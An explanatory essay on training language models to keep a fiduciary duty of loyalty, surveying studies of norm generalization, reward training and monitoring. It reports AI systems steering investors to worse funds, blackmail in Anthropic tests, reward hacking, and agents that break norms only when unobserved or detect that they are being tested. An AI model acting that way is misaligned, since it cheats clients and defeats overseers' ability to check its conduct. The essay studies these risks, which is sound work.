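To test language models' existing knowledge of fiduciary duty, Nay started with more than 18,000 American court opinions from 2018 to 2022 that mentioned a breach of that duty, and kept the 1,000 that discussed it most. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 then broke each opinion into steps, each describing the circumstances, what someone did, and whether the court viewed the action favorably. One step described M&T Bank leaving employees' retirement savings in expensive funds when cheaper versions had the same management, and labeled the court's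 view negative. The model also filtered out unsuitable opinions, leaving just over 500, with a median of seven steps each.

Nay then showed three models the circumstances and the action and asked them to predict the verdict.

| OpenAI model | Correct predictions | Correct when the model was more confident |
|---|---|---|
| curie (2020) | 27% | No confidence scores |
| text-davinci-002 | 73% | 76% |
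| text-davinci-003 (November 2022) | 78% | 81% |

About half the verdicts were positive, so giving the same verdict every time would have scored about 50 percent. The oldest model could score lower because models could also answer "unsure", which was never correct.

The test had weaknesses even at the time. The model with the best score had also written the questions, and Nay's team of paralegals was still checking them. Some questions gave away the answer. In one, the action was that the bank "failed to monitor the Plan's investments", so a reader who knew nothing about fiduciary law could guess the court's view of it.

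These scores are now mainly of historical interest. The models tested in *ContextAdapt* in 2026 recommended the professionally correct action about 96 percent of the time. But a model can know the standard without acting on it. In the experiment by Greubel and colleagues, the chatbot steered investors to the worse provider, even though it almost always identified the better one when asked neutrally. Nay called the test "merely a first step" and proposed using courts' verdicts as rewards in training.

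Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, survey research on designing AI systems to follow legal rules and principles. They find that existing tests mainly measure how well a model does legal work, and seldom whether it obeys the law while doing another job, such as writing an advertisement.

### Three ways to train a norm

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next word in a vast collection of text, and can continue this *pretraining* on chosen documents. To teach loyalty, the developer might choose court opinions about trustees and stories in which an AI adviser turns down a commission and explains why. The model learns how such an adviser is likely to behave, without practicing giving advice, and may then behave that way when it takes the role.

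Fine-tuning on *demonstrations* trains a model on requests paired with good answers, which makes it more likely to answer similar requests in the same way. In one pair, a client asks which of two funds to buy, and the answer recommends the cheaper one and mentions that the firm would have earned $80 more from the other. People can write the answers, or a second model can criticize a draft against written principles and revise it.

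The developer can also use *rewards*. The model writes several answers to the client, and a judge, often another model, scores each one against a written document called a constitution. Suppose the constitution says to recommend what is best for the client and disclose any commission. The judge might give these scores:

- Cheap fund, with the commission disclosed: 1.0
- Cheap fund, with no mention of the commission: 0.6
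- Commission fund: 0

In a simple version of this method, training makes an answer more common if it scores above the model's current average. If the model gives all three answers equally often, the average is 0.53, so training at first encourages the first answer and, slightly, the second, which stays silent about the commission. As the first answer becomes more common, the average rises past the second answer's score of 0.6, and training begins to discourage the second answer.

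If the judge rewarding a model can't tell a good fund from a bad one, the model could learn to sound loyal while choosing funds badly. Nay recounts a similar failure in an experiment where people rewarded a robot hand for grasping a ball, and it learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the ball.

Developers already use these methods to teach broader norms. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that it plays a crucial role in how the AI company Anthropic trains its model Claude. The document is about 20,000 words long, and Anthropic uses it with both demonstrations and rewards, according to the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026). Kolt and colleagues note that an earlier version borrowed principles from sources as different as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service.

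### Refusing harms that training left out

Developers can't give a model an example of every conflict of interest, so training it on a fiduciary norm is useful only if it also applies the norm to cases the examples don't cover. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues found in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas* (June 2026) that some ethical training does generalize in this way. They first trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, to be helpful, without any safety training. The resulting model gave harmful answers to 92 percent of the harmful requests in a standard test.

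The researchers then trained copies of this model on 1,000 examples each, half ordinary helpful answers and half responses to harmful requests. A larger model had revised the responses to harmful requests to fit one of four constitutions, based on virtue, duty, good consequences or subordination to humans. Some copies were trained on many kinds of harmful request, and others only on requests to harass people or only on requests for help with illegal acts. The researchers removed harassment examples that involved chemical or biological harm, and checked that the examples about illegal acts contained no misinformation, so that they could test the models on kinds of harm that were not in their training examples.

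| Constitution behind the examples | Trained on many harms: harmful answers overall | Trained only on harassment: harmful answers on chemical and biological requests | Trained only on illegal acts: harmful answers on misinformation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any of this training | 92.1% | 97.6% | 90.7% |
| Virtue | 4.4% | 44.3% | 13.3% |
| Duty | 6.3% | 36.7% | 15.2% |
| Good consequences | 7.8% | 31.9% | 24.4% |
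| Subordination to humans | 15.8% | 44.3% | 28.9% |

Training on 500 examples about harassment cut harmful answers about chemical and biological dangers by more than half, although the examples never mentioned those dangers. Training on many kinds of harm worked much better. An adviser model trained only on fund commissions might therefore behave somewhat better when selling insurance, but not as well as one also trained on insurance examples.

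The test contains only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The helpful examples make blanket refusal a less likely explanation for the results, and a second test weakens it further. Del Pinal and colleagues asked the models whether they endorsed 360 statements about ethics and authority. Copies trained on duty-based answers to harassment requests agreed with duty-based ethics 96 percent of the time, up from 63 percent, and with utilitarian ethics 35 percent of the time, down from 61 percent. Copies trained on consequence-based answers to the same requests moved in the opposite direction on both. General caution can't explain these opposite shifts, though the models may have learned vocabulary from their training answers as well as any broader outlook.

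The subordinate constitution produced the least safe model in the broad comparison. It told the model to accept goals set by humans, and the people in the test were asking for help with harm. This matters for training a loyal adviser because fiduciaries should not simply obey. A trustee has to use independent judgment, and a lawyer may not help a client deceive a court. A developer who taught obedience as loyalty might get a model that helps its client cheat others, or that cheats the client when the company tells it to.

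### Learning to justify disloyalty

Bad norms can spread too. *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) took everyday rules about fairness and cheating from an existing dataset, built partly from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and used another model to write a self-interested opposite for each rule. The researchers then trained two versions of each of three models, one on the original rules and one on the opposites, with 2,894 examples in each set.

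The models next responded to 100 dilemmas. In some, an assistant had discovered a secret that its user was keeping from a partner. In others, an administrator had learned that an appointment had been based on favoritism. The model had to choose whether to reveal or conceal the information and explain why. Two researchers classified a sample of the explanations without knowing which version of the model had written them.

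With no special prompt, 40 percent of explanations from the untrained version of LLaMA-3.2-11B cited rules or professional limits, and another 40 percent cited moral principles. After training on the self-interested rules, 85 percent appealed to self-interest, such as protecting a reputation. About 65 percent of Pixtral-12B's explanations appealed to self-interest after the same training, but the model often wrote incoherent answers. Qwen-3.5-9B changed less, and about 70 percent of its explanations still appealed to moral principles. There were only about 20 explanations for each version and prompt, so 85 percent means roughly 17 explanations.

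In a larger test of 1,819 situations, 63 percent of the answers from the self-interested version of LLaMA were wrong by the original rule but internally consistent. That is worrying in an adviser, because clients are less likely to spot a bad recommendation when the reasons for it make sense. A client who hears that the commission fund offers "more active oversight" may not realize anything is wrong.

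The result is weaker evidence of spreading than it appears, because the training examples were already full of self-interested reasoning and the models were partly repeating a style they had been taught. Concealment can also be what the duty of loyalty requires, as when a lawyer keeps a client's secret. Training on the original, decent rules also lowered LLaMA's share of correct answers from about 92 to 83 percent, so a developer can't assume that adding respectable norms to the training data will improve a model's judgment.

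Nguyen and colleagues also found that a prompt could override the training. When a system prompt called for honesty and fairness, every sampled explanation from LLaMA cited moral principles, even those from the self-interested version. When the prompt encouraged the opposite, 85 percent of the untrained version's explanations became self-interested. If fiduciary training were equally easy to override, a company could make an AI adviser disloyal by changing its prompt.

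### Training on the reasons for a norm

A model might follow a norm in more situations if it were trained on explanations of the norm's purpose. For example, a model that gives investment advice could be trained on answers that only say "buy the cheap fund", or on answers that also explain that the client can't compare the charges and that an extra $80 for the firm doesn't justify a $100 loss for the client.

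Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, published in May 2026, compares similar approaches on Claude. In one test, the model has an opportunity to blackmail someone. Anthropic reports that training on prompts very similar to the test greatly reduced blackmail but did not improve results on a separate assessment of the model's conduct. Anthropic considers such training risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without making the model much better behaved. A bank that trained its chatbot on the regulator's own test questions would create the same problem.

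Training worked better when it explained the reasons for good behavior. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that the blackmail rate fell from 22 to 15 percent when the training answers showed only good behavior, and to 3 percent when the same answers included ethical reasoning. Anthropic also trained the model on conversations in which it advised people facing ethical dilemmas. About 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this material worked as well as 84 million tokens of scenarios that imitated the test, according to Anthropic. In a passage reprinted by MarketNews, the company says that training on documents about the constitution, combined with stories about a well-behaved AI, cut this kind of misconduct by more than a factor of three.

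Work on smaller models fits these results. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes research on Model Spec Midtraining, which trains a model on documents that link particular behavior to the values behind it. In that research, this training improved how later fine-tuning carried over to new situations.

A developer with a fixed budget should therefore probably spend some of it on explanations of why advisers owe loyalty. But blackmail is a much more obvious wrong than failing to mention a commission. Also, the user faced the dilemma in the advice conversations, whereas a fiduciary's difficulty is usually its own conflict of interest. A model could learn to give wise advice about other people's conflicts without recognizing one in its own instructions.

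### Whom the model should serve

A developer that trains a model to be loyal must decide whose interests come first. Suppose a bank uses another company's model to advise clients on the two funds. A model loyal to the client would recommend the cheaper fund, while one loyal to the bank would recommend the commission fund, which earns the bank an extra $80. The developer's own interests could favor either fund, since it wants to keep the bank's business but would not want to be blamed for bad financial advice.

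Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers could borrow legal ideas such as a duty of loyalty, which would require a model to act strictly in its user's best interests while avoiding wrongdoing. The requirement to avoid wrongdoing protects people like the payers in the Munich experiment, who lost money when medical students became more devoted to someone else. In the survey's example, an assistant that handles a user's financial transactions would stay within its authority, avoid conflicts of interest and ask when an instruction was unclear. Researchers could test this by putting the assistant in unfamiliar situations and recording how often it exceeded its authority or asked for clarification.

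Desai and Riedl (2026) argue in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that current computer science lacks duties of loyalty and rules on conflicts of interest, and that developers should include them when they train models. A standard textbook defines a rational agent as one that chooses the action expected to maximize its performance measure, but the definition doesn't specify whose interests the measure reflects. The shopping assistant in Riedl and Desai's earlier example was obeying its system prompt when it overpaid a favored seller, so training it to follow companies' instructions more reliably would make it more likely to overcharge its users.

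A company has legitimate reasons to limit what its chatbot does, so putting the user first in everything isn't practical either. Fiduciary law suggests a compromise, since a client can agree to a limited service and consent to a conflict after full disclosure. The bank could restrict its chatbot to the bank's own funds and tell clients so, but could not have it secretly present the commission fund as the best choice. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, would require a chatbot to disclose or avoid a conflict, and would let it decline to answer if the conflict was serious enough. For example, a platform funded by payday lenders would have to mention that funding when a user asked about small-business loans.

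The compromise depends on disclosure that clients can use. In the experiment by Greubel and colleagues, the general notice did not stop the bank's chatbot from misleading most investors. A developer could train the model to say how large the commission is and which product pays it, but a bank that wants to sell that product may choose another developer.

### Lange's case for putting the duty on the developer

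Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that the fiduciary duties belong to the people who control the model. Developers decide how an assistant is trained, what it remembers and when its personality changes. Users can't inspect those decisions, and over months they come to rely on the assistant and tell it a lot about themselves.

In Lange's account, a person becomes a fiduciary by undertaking to act for someone else. Control over that person's interests isn't enough, since employers have such control over employees without being their fiduciaries. A developer makes this commitment by designing an assistant that appears attentive and concerned, so that people rely on it. The commitment is stronger for a companion or a source of sensitive advice than for a tool used once. If different companies control different parts of the system, each owes the duties that go with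 its part, so a bank that sets a chatbot's sales objectives would owe loyalty in setting them.

Lange derives four duties from this relationship:

- Loyalty forbids developers to put their own interest in keeping people engaged ahead of users' interests.
- Care requires them to look for harms that build up too slowly for a single user to notice.
- Good faith limits the purposes for which they may change an assistant that people rely on.
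- Candor requires them to tell users about important changes.

On this view, training a model to behave loyally doesn't discharge the developer's own duty. Suppose a company earns more when people spend longer talking to its assistant. It could train the assistant not to flatter users and still have a financial reason to weaken that training later. Lange considers this conflict of interest a breach even if no user is harmed, as it is when a trustee buys trust property. The developer must remove the conflict if it can. Otherwise it must keep the conflict from influencing decisions, for instance by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the assistant's behavior and allowing independent reviews. If that fails, it must stop the conflicted activity.

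The argument depends heavily on the undertaking. A company could reply that a friendly tone is only a style of conversation and that its terms of service make no such commitment. Lange answers that fiduciary law has long recognized commitments that a contract tries to disclaim. That is a fair account of the doctrine, but a court might still hesitate to find a commitment in a chatbot's manner. Lange also cites critics of earlier proposals to make digital platforms fiduciaries, who warned that the label could discourage stronger regulation. Lange's own proposal covers only assistants that people use over long periods, and Lange presents it as an addition to regulation.

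Placing the fiduciary duty on the developer also makes penalties possible, though the expected penalty may still be small. Users can't see the training objectives, just as a child can't see a trustee's accounts, and a breach that causes no harm, as Lange describes, would be even harder for them to notice. Unless outsiders can inspect those objectives, much would depend on whether the developer's staff took the duty seriously.

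### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies trained a model on fiduciary texts and compared it with a control on choices where disloyalty is rewarded. Del Pinal and colleagues compared training materials in a suitable way, but their models gave up nothing by refusing a harmful request. Wu and colleagues tested airline assistants with a commission at stake, but changed only the assistants' instructions.

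Researchers could train copies of an open model on documents about trustees, guardians and lawyers that explain why loyalty matters. They would train a second group of copies on the same amount of text about honesty and competent service, with no mention of putting a client's interests first, and a third group on text about an unrelated subject. None of the documents would mention financial advisers. Each group needs several separately trained copies, because two copies trained on the same documents can turn out differently by chance.

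All the copies would then advise clients on behalf of a firm, comparing a cheap fund with a worse, more expensive one that earns the firm more. The prompts would state the commission without using the word "fiduciary". If the copies trained on fiduciary texts recommended the cheap fund more often than those trained on honesty and service, the duty of loyalty would have added something beyond general decency. Researchers should also include cases where the expensive fund is better, because a model that had only learned to avoid commissions would give those clients bad advice.

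A harder test would reward the model as well as the firm for disloyalty. After the first stage, researchers could train every copy further and give it a reward each time a simulated client bought the commission fund. They would record how much of this training each copy needed before it recommended that fund half the time. If the fiduciary copies reached that point as quickly as the others, a company could remove their loyalty by training them on its sales figures.

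## Whether a trained model can hold a norm as people do

If a bank could train the loyalty out of a model, that alone wouldn't prove the model had never held the norm, because a job can make a loyal person less loyal too. A fair comparison between models and people has to start with what it takes for a person to hold a norm.

### How people come to hold a norm

In *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, Kelman (2006) recalls an early experiment in which seventh-grade students heard a message about comic books that contradicted their own opinions, and then wrote essays. Kelman pressed some of them to agree with the message, partly by offering an attractive reward, and left others much freer. The students under pressure agreed more in their essays, but a later questionnaire showed that the freer students had changed their minds more.

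Kelman went on to distinguish three ways in which people accept influence. The last column applies them to the adviser choosing between two funds.

| | Why the person goes along | When the behavior appears | When the adviser recommends the cheap fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | To gain a reward or approval, or to avoid a punishment | When whoever controls the reward can observe it | When the compliance department reads the file |
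| Identification | To keep a relationship or role that helps define them | When something brings the relationship or role to mind | After a reminder of a professional oath |
| Internalization | Because the behavior fits their own values | Whenever those values bear on the choice | With or without a reminder or a reviewer |

For *Compliance, identification, and internalization* (1958), Kelman played Black college freshmen a taped interview about the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling on school segregation. Depending on the group, the speaker seemed to have power over things the students needed, or to be attractive, or credible, or none of these. The students then gave their opinions three times. The powerful speaker's influence showed only when the speaker could see the answers. The attractive speaker's influence showed as long as the students had the speaker in mind, and the credible speaker's influence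 showed even when neither condition was met.

Kelman adds that competing values or pressure can override internalized behavior. An adviser can sincerely hold the norm of loyalty and still break it under pressure during a bad month.

Gintis (2003), in *The Hitchhiker’s Guide to Altruism*, explains how societies instill such norms. Parents teach them first, and then gossip, ostracism, rituals, schools and churches reinforce them. Cooter's guilt penalty fits this account, as do shame and lost self-esteem. Gintis describes human goals as "socially programmable", because upbringing changes what people want as well as what they think will benefit them.

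People also copy others who are doing better, and this can wear a norm away. In Gintis's mathematical model, following an altruistic norm costs people a share *s* of their evolutionary fitness. A share *g* of those who didn't learn the norm at home pick it up from the rest of society, and *a* measures how readily people copy the better-off. Once everyone holds the norm, it survives if

a < (g − s) / (1 − g).

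If s is 0.10 and g is 0.30, the norm survives as long as a is below about 0.29. If g falls to 0.15, the limit drops to about 0.06. The model describes change across generations rather than within a career, but it shows why even sincerely held norms need support. For an adviser, that support includes guilt, membership of a profession that shares the norm, the expectations of clients and colleagues, and a reputation that carries over to the next job.

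Some people barely internalize norms at all. Gintis notes that sociopaths often imitate empathy and helpfulness, but only while it suits them.

### Norms taught as prices

Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, argue that training with rewards tends to produce something like this imitation in AI agents, meaning models that pursue goals by taking actions. They don't suppose that the agents develop secret aims of their own. Their argument has seven premises:

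1. Reward training shapes a model only by scoring its behavior.
2. A reward can teach a norm only as a price, a cost for breaking it. It can't remove an action from the options that the model weighs, so a large enough gain outweighs the norm.
3. Training charges the price only when the scoring picks up a violation. A model that always complies and a model that complies only where it would be caught both pay nothing.
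4. Training also rewards finished tasks, and sometimes only an unnoticed violation will finish one. In those cases it favors the model that commits the violation.
5. Agents at work mostly act without being scored, can often tell whether anyone would notice a violation, can sometimes prevent it from being noticed, and may face larger gains than they met in training.
6. Some norms should hold however much a violation would help with the task, and whether or not anyone would notice.
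7. Nobody should rely on an agent to keep those norms without evidence of what it does when violations would go unnoticed, and such evidence doesn't currently exist.

Baum and colleagues conclude that developers should make violations of these norms impossible instead of training agents not to choose them.

Their main example is an agent that negotiates a deal by email and must never disclose the private content of the messages it handles. The norm covers forwarding, quoting and paraphrasing, as well as methods nobody has thought of yet. It also excludes closing the deal as a reason to disclose anything, though a threat to someone's safety might be one. Eisenberg's bus passengers, who would never consider picking a pocket, have this attitude to theft. A scoring system captures neither the norm's open-ended scope nor its exclusion of certain reasons, because it only adds and subtracts points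 for particular emails.

To see what training would then reward, suppose the agent trains on 100 stalled negotiations that it can rescue only by disclosing a private message. It earns 1 point for closing a deal and loses 3 if a reviewer notices a disclosure. A reviewer would notice in 80 of the negotiations.

| What the agent does | Points where the reviewer would notice (80) | Points where the reviewer would miss it (20) | Total |
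|---|---|---|---|
| Never discloses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Discloses only where the reviewer would miss it | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Always discloses | −160 | 20 | −140 |

Training strongly discourages constant disclosure, but it rewards selective disclosure more than honesty. Raising the penalty from 3 points to 300 wouldn't change that, because an agent that discloses selectively never incurs it.

Baum and colleagues call the strength of the reward for finishing tasks "goal pressure". If each deal earned 2 points, the selective agent's lead would double to 40. If a deal still earned 1 point, but an agent got half a point for stopping and reporting that it couldn't close a deal properly, the honest agent would earn 50 points and the selective one 60, so the lead would shrink to 10. But if developers reward stopping too generously, agents might give up on tasks they could have finished honestly.

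A breach is profitable when G > p × D + m, where G is the gain, p is the chance that the reviewer notices, and D is the 3-point penalty. The scores don't show whether training has also produced anything like m, a reluctance that remains when p is zero. Even if it has, Baum and colleagues expect the agent to weigh that reluctance against the gain. A deal worth far more than any in training could then lead the agent to disclose even with the reviewer watching.

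Researchers can stage a test in which the agent seems unwatched. If it discloses a message, they have caught it breaking the norm. If it doesn't, it may have recognized the test, since models have behaved differently when they inferred that they were being tested. More realistic tests help, but they can't directly show what an agent does when it isn't being recorded.

### People learn from rewards too

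Parents can punish only the lies they catch, so a child who lies only when it's safe is never punished. Some people still grow up to tell the truth when a lie would never be discovered, so a learner can become more honest than its rewards and punishments require.

But parents also explain, set an example and tell stories, and Kelman's comic-book experiment suggests that pressure alone is a poor way to change minds. The learner matters too, since a sociopath may grow up with the same rules and punishments as everyone else without internalizing the rules. The analogy with people therefore depends on whether a language model brings anything to its training that functions like a normal child's capacity to internalize norms.

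This disagreement is part of a wider one. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* describes one camp that expects powerful AI systems to pursue their goals ruthlessly, and another that points out that people and current language models can behave otherwise.

A second objection comes from *Reward is not the optimization target*, which argues that a reward strengthens the computations in a network that led to the rewarded behavior, rather than giving the agent a goal. Rewarding an agent for picking up trash therefore builds routines for recognizing trash, looking for it and putting it away. The email agent could similarly learn to check every recipient against a list of approved people. That check might run whether or not a reviewer was reading, and might never take the value of the deal into account.

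Baum and colleagues accept that something like a true constraint might form inside a network. They limit their claim to what the scoring encodes and favors, not what the network ends up containing. This limit is sensible, but it weakens the claim that a large enough gain will outweigh the norm. That claim holds only if the model has learned to weigh the norm against gains, and the scoring alone can't establish that it has.

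If both kinds of agent earn the same reward, other features of training decide which one emerges. A rule never to disclose is simpler than a rule with an exception for unwatched moments, but a model that can already tell when someone is watching could easily use that ability. An earlier version of the argument, in *Norms at a Price* (Baum, Binkytė and Jahn, 2026), left open which tendency wins. The later version adds goal pressure, which favors the selective agent wherever breaking the norm unnoticed earns more. How strongly it does so depends on how many training tasks are like the stalled negotiations. If the agent could close every deal honestly, selective disclosure would earn nothing extra.

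### Teaching without a price

Besides using rewards, developers fine-tune models on demonstrations or explanatory documents. Baum and colleagues concede in a footnote that this fine-tuning does not penalize violations. They maintain that it still leaves unknown how the model behaves when nobody would notice, because the training data contain no record of that behavior.

A document can describe what a loyal trustee does when alone with the accounts, and a model may learn from that description much as a child learns from a story. Developers can't check the result by watching, but the lack of a record of unobserved conduct limits what they can know about the model more than what they can teach it.

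A developer can also give the model a written norm to consult, such as the constitution by Askell and colleagues. Baum and colleagues reply that a model might treat the document as binding, or might follow it only where doing so usually earns a reward. Either way, the model would behave the same wherever someone would notice a violation.

Later reward training could undo what the documents taught. Anthropic tested this by training several versions of a small model on different materials, then giving each one reward training aimed at harmlessness. The versions that behaved better before the reward training still behaved better after it. This is encouraging, but the training rewarded good behavior, so it didn't test what would happen if a model were rewarded for selling the commission fund.

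Anthropic also concluded that the blackmail in its earlier experiments came largely from pretraining rather than from badly chosen rewards. Rewards are therefore not the only source of a model's dispositions, good or bad.

### Where people and models differ

Pretraining is also the best support for the analogy with people. Before a model is rewarded for anything, it has read countless descriptions of how people behave. Del Pinal and colleagues favor the hypothesis that later training mostly brings out and refines one of the characters a model has already learned to simulate, which would explain why the effects of their narrow ethical training spread to other kinds of harm. Training a model to keep confidences might then bring out a character who cares about the people concerned. In most of the texts the model has read, such a character keeps their secrets even when no one is watching.

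When a trained model follows a norm as part of a character, this is closer to what Kelman called identification than to internalization. The behavior lasts while the character is in place, and a company can use a system prompt to give the model a different one.

Kelman's 1958 design would be a reasonable way to test whether a model can hold a norm as people do. Researchers could train some copies of a model with rewards for loyal advice, others on stories about loyal advisers, and others on the reasons for loyalty. They would then ask each group for advice, using prompts that mention both the role and a reviewer, only the role, or neither. If models resemble people, the first group should give loyal advice only when the prompt mentions a reviewer, the second whenever it mentions the role, and the third in every case. However, the copies might guess that someone was recording their answers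 even when the prompt didn't mention a reviewer.

Most of the things that sustain a norm in people have no clear counterpart in a model. Reputation is the most obvious example. The philosopher David Gauthier argued in 1986 that it can be rational to keep agreements even when nobody would notice a breach, provided that others can judge a person's character better than chance and will refuse to deal with cheats. Baum and colleagues argue that a trained model meets neither condition, because training can't detect its disposition and the model has no lasting interests for exclusion to harm. Customers can abandon a disloyal chatbot, but the company that runs it bears the loss.

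Nobody has shown that breaking a norm troubles a model the way guilt troubles a person. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, warn against making human psychology the test, since AI systems may sustain norms by other means. They study norms in groups and look for members that have a stake, meaning something they act as if they care about, and that can affect one another's stakes. Without these conditions, regular behavior may only reproduce norms that people enforced on one another elsewhere. An adviser model that works alone may have learned its loyalty this way, from people whose clients and colleagues held them to it.

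The end of training doesn't disqualify a model from holding a norm, since people also keep some norms after the pressure that maintained them has gone. But most people continue to meet colleagues and clients who expect them to keep their norms. A model typically stays the same until its developer retrains it, which may change a great deal at once.

A disloyal model can also affect more clients than a disloyal person. A profession with a few sociopaths among thousands of advisers can still serve most people well. But if a bank uses one model for all its clients and that model is loyal only when watched, every client in an unwatched conversation has a disloyal adviser.

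Baum and colleagues would object to relying on an AI agent's character even if someone could verify it. They see no reason to let an agent make exceptions and answer for them later, as we usually let people whose character we trust. They would have any email the agent writes to someone outside the approved recipients go through a checkpoint, and leave exceptions to a human. They cite fiduciary law as a precedent because it removes options that involve a conflict of interest when nobody can verify a person's motives.

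The precedent is weaker than Baum and colleagues suggest. The law forbids trustees to buy trust property, but a trustee can still do it through a secret company, whereas an AI agent without access to a file cannot read it. Legal scholars also disagree about how far judges already look at motives. And clients hire fiduciaries for their judgment, which no checkpoint can replace. A bank can remove a fund that pays commission from its chatbot's list, but it can't list every slanted comparison between the remaining funds. Baum and colleagues accept that norms against misleading people are often too open-ended to enforce this way, and that something like a good disposition may be unavoidable there. Much of an adviser's loyalty consists of following such open-ended norms.

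### Looking inside the model

Researchers can examine a model's internal activity in a way that nobody can examine an adviser's conscience. They can look for a signal that tracks whether someone is watching, suppress it, and see whether the advice changes. If the model starts recommending the commission fund, its loyalty was conditional on being watched. If nothing changes, the model may be loyal, or the researchers may have missed a second signal, so the test is better at detecting conditional loyalty than at proving unconditional loyalty.

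Internal evidence could also distinguish a norm that a large enough gain would override from one that excludes the gain from consideration. A model that still recommends the cheap fund when the other pays a $10,000 commission might switch at $1 million, and researchers can't test every amount. But if they could trace how the model reaches its recommendation and found that the commission played no part, they would have some reason to expect the same advice at any amount. Such a model would resemble the adviser who never thinks of weighing the $80.

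Baum and colleagues doubt that current methods can provide assurance that a model follows a norm when unobserved. Researchers often check their measurements against a model's observed behavior, which doesn't show what it does unobserved. They can instead build a model that complies only when watched and check that their tools detect it. But a model built for this test may be much easier to detect than one whose training rewarded it for escaping notice. Anthropic acknowledges that its auditing can't yet rule out a model choosing by itself to take catastrophic action.

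The measurements can also become unreliable if developers train on them. If a developer penalizes a model whenever an internal signal suggests disloyalty, training may change the signal without removing the disloyalty. Developers who want to use such signals as evidence would have to keep at least some of them out of training.
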